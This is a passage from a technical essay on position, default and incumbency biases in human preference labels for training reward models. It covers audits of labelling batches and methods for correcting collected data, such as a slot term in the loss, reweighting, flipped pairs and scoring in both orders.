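Half the difference gives c = 0.20, and half the sum gives L + κ = 0.20. To separate L from κ, the collector needs to repeat the experiment with people who normally use B. If they choose A 55 per cent of the time after A's turns and 45 per cent after B's, c is again 0.20, but L − κ is zero. A's lead (L) and the advantage a model has among its regular users (κ) are then both 0.10, assuming that both groups are equally attached to their own model.

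A collector who compared the models only in A's conversations with its own users would have measured a lead of 0.41 for A, four times the true lead. With 400 votes per win rate, the standard error of c is about 0.07 in either group. The main drawback is that half the conversations start with a model the user might not have chosen.

One objection is that continuing its own conversation may give a model a real advantage, because it can build on its earlier assumptions and keep to the same plan and format. If so, removing the advantage would penalise the incumbent for consistency that is useful to the user.

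Automatic tests suggest that the incumbent's advantage is often real, but that a model can also do worse after its own turns than after another model's. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had nine models write the last turn of dialogues whose earlier turns came from the same model or from each of the others. Programs scored the answers, so raters' habits could not affect the result. On a test of following accumulated instructions, switching the model that wrote the earlier turns changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points. GPT-5-nano did 13 points better after Claude Sonnet 4.5's turns than after its own, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 did almost 8 points worse after GPT-5-nano's.

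Khraishi and colleagues explained 70 to 74 per cent of this variation by adding two numbers, one for how much a model's turns help other models and one for how well a model continues from turns it didn't write. Both answers in a comparison would share part of the benefit of good earlier turns, so that part wouldn't affect the vote. The difference in how well the two models continue would still affect it.

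A model's own earlier replies sometimes make its later ones worse. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, found that models carry over errors from the conversation. In one example, a model asked to switch to a different plotting method kept a setting from the old one, which introduced a bug. When one-sentence summaries replaced the earlier replies, response quality, as judged by GPT-5, often stayed about the same.

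The objection is therefore a good reason to measure c, but not to ignore it or assume that it is positive. A company deciding whether users should switch models halfway through a conversation should take c into account, but one deciding which model to offer for new conversations should exclude it from L. A reward model receives the earlier turns as part of the prompt, so it can legitimately learn that a good answer fits them. The collector can keep all the labels for training, as long as each model wrote about half of the histories.

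Blinding can't ensure that c measures only usefulness, because users may recognise the style of the last few turns and prefer responses that continue it. New raters who read only a neutral summary of the conversation would be less influenced by that style, though they might also miss real continuity.

### The first batch

A first batch of about 800 labels can detect a 55:45 tilt and will reveal most faults in the software. Some pairs in the batch should have an obviously better response, placed equally often in each slot so that a rater can't pass the test by always clicking on one side. Survey researchers ask a few people to explain how they understand each question, and Eckman and colleagues recommend the same testing for labelling instructions.

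Reading behaviour helps to explain any tilt in the labels. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairs so that raters had to uncover it with the mouse. The 300 raters disproportionately skipped the later parts of responses, so a response with its best point at the end may lose for that reason. Raters went back to at least one part of the text in 54 per cent of trials. In 74 per cent of those trials, the last response they returned to was the one they then chose, probably to confirm their decision. The slot, which software assigns at random, is therefore a better measure of recency effects than the text a rater read last, because the rater may have chosen before rereading it.

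Blurring makes reading slower and less natural, so it suits a small study better than a whole collection. Recording scrolling and voting time disrupts raters less, but they should know the software does it. If the first batch shows a clear bias, the collector should change the screen or the instructions and run another batch before buying more labels.

The following audit works for every batch, including the first. Its thresholds are rules of thumb based on reasoning, not experiments.

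| What to log | What to compute | What should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Slot of each response on the rater's screen | First slot's share of decided votes, overall and for each type of task | A 95 per cent interval that excludes 50 per cent, or opposite tilts in different tasks |
| Model behind each response | How often each model came first against each rival | A share outside 48 to 52 per cent once there are several hundred comparisons |
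| Rater | Each rater's share of votes for the first slot | More than 65 or less than 35 per cent over 200 labels |
| Both votes on every repeated pair, swapped or not | Pairs won twice by the first slot and twice by the second; reversals with and without a swap | Unequal counts beyond chance, or many more reversals after a swap |
| Place of each pair in the rater's session, and the pairs before it | First slot's share and tie rate early and late in the session | A tilt or tie rate that grows with time |
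| Time and manner in which each response appeared | Differences in delivery between models | One model's responses appearing at once while its rival's appear gradually |
| Starting state of every button and slider | Share of answers equal to the starting value | Any preselected choice, or a cluster of answers at the starting value |
| Time to vote and scrolling | First slot's share among votes too quick for reading both responses | A much stronger tilt in quick votes than in slow ones |
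| Rater's usual model and the author of the earlier turns | Win rates for each combination | A model that wins mainly among its own users or in its own conversations |

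## How to correct labels already collected

How an existing dataset can be corrected depends mainly on what the collector stored with each label. The standard reward-model loss uses only a chosen and a rejected response (described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025), so a file prepared for training may contain nothing else.

### When only "chosen" and "rejected" survive

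Nobody can estimate δ from such a file, because it doesn't show which slot won.

A record of the order in which raters saw the responses may still exist. The scores in HelpSteer2-Preference, for instance, refer to "Response 1" and "Response 2", the same names used in the raters' answer options, so the numbers probably match the order raters saw. It also helps to find out how the software set that order. If it drew a random order for each rater, order probably didn't favour any model much, and the main problem is that the reward differences estimated from the labels are too small.

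Without either kind of evidence, the best check is to collect new labels. Suppose model A beat model B in 60 per cent of 2,000 old comparisons. The collector draws 800 of those pairs at random and shows them to new raters, with A first exactly half the time. A now wins 52 per cent. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 2 points, so a gap of 8 means that something other than the responses probably helped A the first time. The cause could be the slot, a default or a difference between the two groups of raters. The test can't distinguish between these, but it shows that the old labels need replacing or at least a warning.

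### A loss with a term for the slot

If the slots survive, the developer can add δ to the usual loss:

L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected + sδ).

Here s is +1 if the chosen response was in the first slot and −1 if it was in the second. Training adjusts δ together with the reward network.

Take one label, and suppose that the reward model currently scores the chosen response 0.5 above the rejected one and that δ is 0.4. Training pushes the two rewards apart in proportion to 1 minus the probability that the formula gives to the recorded choice:

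| Version of the loss | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Push on the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without δ | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| With δ, chosen response first | σ(0.9) = 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| With δ, chosen response second | σ(0.1) = 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

A win from the second slot moves the rewards 64 per cent more than a win from the first, because the response won despite the raters' lean toward the first slot. After training, the developer scores responses with r alone. If the formula is right, including δ in training also reverses the shrinkage, since δ accounts for the part of each vote that came from the slot. The labels still contain less information than labels from raters without a lean, so the rewards remain less precise.

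The value of s has to describe what each rater saw. If three raters saw a pair in different orders, their majority verdict has no single s, so the developer should train on the individual votes. Direct preference optimization uses a loss of the same form, so sδ can go in the same place. The developer can also add terms for defaults and incumbents. If an AI judge chose which response to preselect, the default term may absorb some of the quality that the judge recognised.

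Search engines have long used this approach for clicks, which depend on a result's position on the page as well as its relevance. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) analyses the common "two-tower" design, in which one network estimates relevance and another estimates the effect of position. During training, the sum of their outputs is used to predict clicks. Afterwards, the search engine uses only the relevance network. In simulations with a known position effect, these models recovered that effect when their assumptions matched the simulated users' behaviour and the data made it possible to separate the effects of position and relevance.

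*DIAL* tests an order term on AI judges. When one item in each pair came first 75 per cent of the time in its simulations, the rankings from methods that ignored order got worse. With real judgements from five order-sensitive AI judges, the methods with an order term stayed stable even when only 5 per cent of comparisons had the slots swapped. But *DIAL* models its human votes without an order term, so these results support the method but don't show how much it would improve a reward model trained on human labels.

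### When the rewards can absorb δ

If A always came first and B always second, training can raise δ and lower the rewards of A's responses by the same amount without changing the loss. Training will still return a value for δ, but it depends on the parameters' starting values and on any penalties for large values. A developer who trusted that δ might remove a real advantage of A's or leave a false one in place.

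A reward model scores text instead of giving each AI model a fixed strength, which can help separate the effect of the slot from the quality of the response. If A and B sometimes write almost identical responses, the reward model has to score those about equally, so any difference in their win rates suggests a slot effect. Hager and colleagues prove a version of this for search results, and in their simulations the separation worked even when no result ever changed position. But it failed when they withheld 36 of the 136 text features that had determined the ranking. They also warn that deep networks can give very different scores to similar inputs, and recommend simpler models when nobody has randomised the positions. Reward models are usually large networks, and AI models often have recognisable styles, so similar text is a weak basis for estimating δ.

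Taking δ from other data is safer. Suppose that A always came first and won 60 per cent of the time, so r_A − r_B + δ is 0.41. If swapped duplicates from the same raters and the same interface give a δ of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.08, the developer can fix δ at 0.20 in the loss. A's lead is then 0.21, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.05 to 0.37 that reflects only the uncertainty about δ.

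Biases tied to a permanent feature of the text are harder to correct, because swapping the order of the answers doesn't change the feature. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied AI judges that prefer elaborate answers in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*. If every answer has its own quality score, comparisons alone can't separate that preference from quality. In all 48 sets of comparisons, the researchers could change the assumed size of the bias without worsening the fit, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons didn't help. The same would be true of a preference for familiar phrasing, or of incumbency if every rater already used A.

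Xu and colleagues offer two remedies. One is to present the same content in a plain and an elaborate version, so that only the style differs. The other is to apply a correction only if the corrected model agrees with a few trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected model does. With ten or more trusted labels, no harmful correction passed this test in 6,000 trials, although the true error rate could still be as high as 6 per cent. With 40 trusted labels, helpful corrections passed only 59 per cent of the time. For incumbency, the trusted labels could come from people who use neither model.

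### Reweighting by the chance of each slot

Another method gives more weight to labels from the rarer arrangement. Suppose that A came first in 800 of 1,000 comparisons with an equally good B, and that raters pick the first slot 60 per cent of the time. A wins 480 comparisons from the first slot and 80 from the second, or 56 per cent in all. To correct this, the developer divides each label by the chance that A had the slot it occupied:

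| A's slot | Comparisons | A's wins | Weight | Weighted comparisons | Weighted wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 800 | 480 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Second | 200 | 80 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 1,000 | 400 |

A now has 1,000 weighted wins in 2,000 weighted comparisons, which is the correct 50 per cent. The calculation doesn't use δ or assume that order affects every pair equally, but the developer needs the right chances, which may differ between rivals and between tasks such as chat and code.

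Reweighting reduces precision, since a few heavily weighted labels dominate the result. In this example the 1,000 labels give about as much precision as 640 from a balanced design, and if A had come first 95 per cent of the time they would give only as much as 190. Reweighting also doesn't correct the shrinkage in the rewards, because it approximates a dataset with randomly assigned slots.

If A never came second, weighting doesn't change the result. There are no labels with A second to give extra weight to, and the labels with A first all get a weight of 1. Hager and colleagues found this in their simulations, where weighting reduced the distortion at various levels of randomisation but made no difference when the positions were fixed.

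They recommend improving the model first and using weights for errors that remain. Here, that means fitting δ in the loss, letting it vary with length or task if necessary, and then repeating the training with weights. If the weighted and unweighted versions rank the models differently, the order effect probably doesn't follow the simple formula.

### Training on both orders

Developers often add a copy of each pair with the responses swapped and the label adjusted to match. Like shuffling, this removes a pairwise model's incentive to favour either slot, but it doesn't correct wrong labels. If a hurried rater picked the left-hand response, b, over a better response, a, both versions of the pair still train the model to prefer b. The copy adds nothing for a pointwise model, because the loss is the same in either order.

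Wang and colleagues tested flipped copies on HelpSteer2-Preference. They trained a pairwise model that writes a comparison of two responses and then names the better one, and measured its accuracy on RewardBench, a set of pairs with known winners:

| Training data | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With flipped copies | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
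| Without flipped copies | 86.8 | 95.8 | 76.1 | 89.5 | 86.0 |

Each row in the paper's table removes one ingredient from the full model, which scored 88.1. The benefit of flipping is reported as 1.3 points, which matches only a comparison between the full model and the row without flipped copies. That row scored higher than a reduced version listed above it, at 86.1, but this doesn't mean that dropping the copies raised accuracy, because the removals are not cumulative.

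Most of the benefit came from the hard chat questions, while accuracy on ordinary chat and reasoning fell slightly. Wang and colleagues attribute the benefit to reduced position bias, but they don't report how often either model's choice changed when the responses were swapped. Flipping also doubles the number of training examples, which could help for reasons unrelated to position bias.

A more direct test comes from Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, who trained AI judges with 8 billion parameters on the same pairs in different ways. One response in each pair was worse by design, so no human order effect could have influenced the labels. The table shows how often each judge changed its verdict when the responses swapped places:

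| Training method | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Each pair in one random order | 36.7% | 32.9% |
| Each pair in both orders | 36.8% | 27.7% |
| Both orders, with a reward only if both verdicts are right | 28.7% | 26.0% |

Training on both orders made no difference on the first benchmark, and the improvement on the second was about 18 of its 350 pairs. Rewarding the judge only when it was right in both orders worked better, but more than a quarter of its verdicts still changed when the order was swapped. The researchers also trained a pointwise judge, whose verdicts can't depend on the order. It gave the two responses equal scores in only 8 to 9 per cent of pairs.

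More training data may also help. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) reports that two pairwise judges became steadily more consistent across orders as they trained on more examples.

### Scoring in both orders

A developer can remove a pairwise model's remaining lean by scoring each pair in both orders and using only the content part of the score, described earlier:

½[s(a, b) − s(b, a)].

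Suppose s(a, b) is 1.4 and s(b, a) is 0.6. The model picks whichever response comes first, but more strongly when that response is a. Subtracting the two scores cancels any constant bonus for the first slot, and the averaged score of ½(1.4 − 0.6) = 0.4 favors a.

Testing each pair once in a random order is not an adequate substitute for testing it in both orders. At its most biased, Kirin's evaluator would have been right in 57.1 per cent of pairs with a single random order, compared with 64.7 per cent when averaged over both orders. A random order prevents the bonus from consistently helping the right answers, but the bonus still overrides the content in many pairs. A test that always uses the same order can be even more misleading. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that changing the order lowered one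 reward model's accuracy on an instruction-following test from 75.8 to 29.6 per cent.

The average should use scores on the log-odds scale. Converting the two scores in the example to probabilities first gives an average probability of 57.8 per cent, or 0.32 in log-odds instead of 0.4. *DIAL* shows that probabilities averaged this way generally don't fit any single set of Bradley-Terry scores. If a judge gives verdicts without scores, two conflicting verdicts can count as a tie.

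Scoring in both orders doubles the computation. It also leaves the human labels unchanged, so a model trained on labels that favoured A will still favour A's style in both orders.

### Discarding raters and close pairs

Filtering usually makes a dataset look more reliable. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues first dropped about 10 per cent of pairs because even the three most similar scores were too far apart, then dropped the 22 per cent of the remaining pairs whose average score rounded to zero. Agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after the first step and 0.878 after the second. Much of that increase is automatic, because the filtering keeps scores that agree.

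Keeping only the labels that raters agree on can strengthen an order effect. Suppose three raters see two equally good responses in the same order, and each picks the first response 60 per cent of the time. All three pick the first response in 21.6 per cent of such pairs and the second in 6.4 per cent. If the collector keeps only unanimous verdicts, the first response wins 77 per cent of them. Drawing the order independently for each rater prevents the effect from growing in this way.

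Dropping close pairs removes many of the votes that order could have changed, but it also removes the finest distinctions. A reward model trained without those pairs has no examples of how to score two nearly equal responses. A strict filter can also discard much of the data. Jia and colleagues kept only the pairs that an AI judge got right in both orders, which left 500 of 1,000. That loss was acceptable because they needed a small set of reliable examples to start training. Applied to human labels, a filter like this would require two votes on every pair and would mostly keep the easy ones.

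Discarding inconsistent raters can change whose judgements remain. A rater who picks the response they prefer 80 per cent of the time will reverse their choice on 32 per cent of swapped duplicates even with no order effect. A rule that removes anyone who reverses on at least five of ten duplicates would remove about 19 per cent of such raters by chance. It would also remove a larger share of the raters given the hardest pairs. In Krosnick and Alwin's survey, order had more influence on respondents with less education and smaller vocabularies, so filtering for order effects may remove more of these people. That matters most when the raters are supposed to represent the public.

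Giving each rater their own δ preserves more of the data. If a rater picks the left-hand response in 80 per cent of evenly matched pairs, their δ is 1.39, and their vote for the right-hand response in such a pair moves the rewards four times as much as a vote for the left-hand one. Only labels from a rater who picks the same side whatever the responses contribute nothing and can be dropped.

### Removing position information from inside a reward model

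Fein and colleagues tried to remove a position bias from five trained reward models by editing their internal activity. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and moved the correct answer between options A, B, C and D. For each option, they averaged a model's internal activity when the correct answer was there and subtracted the average when it was elsewhere. The result was a direction, meaning a pattern of activity associated with that position. They then removed the part of the activity that lay along these directions before the model calculated its reward.

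The results varied between models. On school mathematics questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points for an older model, DeBERTa. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the most accurate of the five on a general test, it barely changed, from 7.6 to 7.7. Average accuracy on that general test fell by less than one point.

"Position" here means an answer's place in a list of options, not the slot in which a rater saw a response, so the edit doesn't correct order effects in the labels. If A's responses were in the slot raters favored, the effect remains in a pointwise reward model as extra reward for A's style, and Fein and colleagues list sensitivity to model styles among the biases that resist this kind of edit. A pairwise model might represent the slot in a removable way, but scoring each pair in both orders already cancels a constant preference for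 one slot and doesn't require access to the model's internal activity.

### Matching the correction to the data

More than one row can apply to the same dataset.

| What is available | What to do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Only chosen and rejected responses | Look for the original record, or relabel a sample with balanced slots | An order effect of unknown size |
| Proof of random slots, but no record of them | Use the labels as they are | Smaller reward differences |
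| Slots, with every model often in both | Fit δ in the loss and drop it when scoring | Errors if δ varies between pairs |
| Slots, with a model rarely in one of them | Fit δ, then compare the result with a reweighted version | Low precision |
| A model always in the same slot, plus swapped duplicates from the same raters and interface | Fix δ at the value from the duplicates | Uncertainty about δ |
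| A model always in the same slot, and no other source for δ | Collect comparisons with the slots exchanged | No reliable correction until then |
| At least a few hundred labels from each rater | Give each rater a δ, pulled towards the average | Raters who ignore the responses |
| A record of preselected responses or each rater's usual model | Add a term for each, if it varies between comparisons | Real matches between user and model |
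| A finished pairwise reward model | Score every pair in both orders | Errors in the labels themselves |
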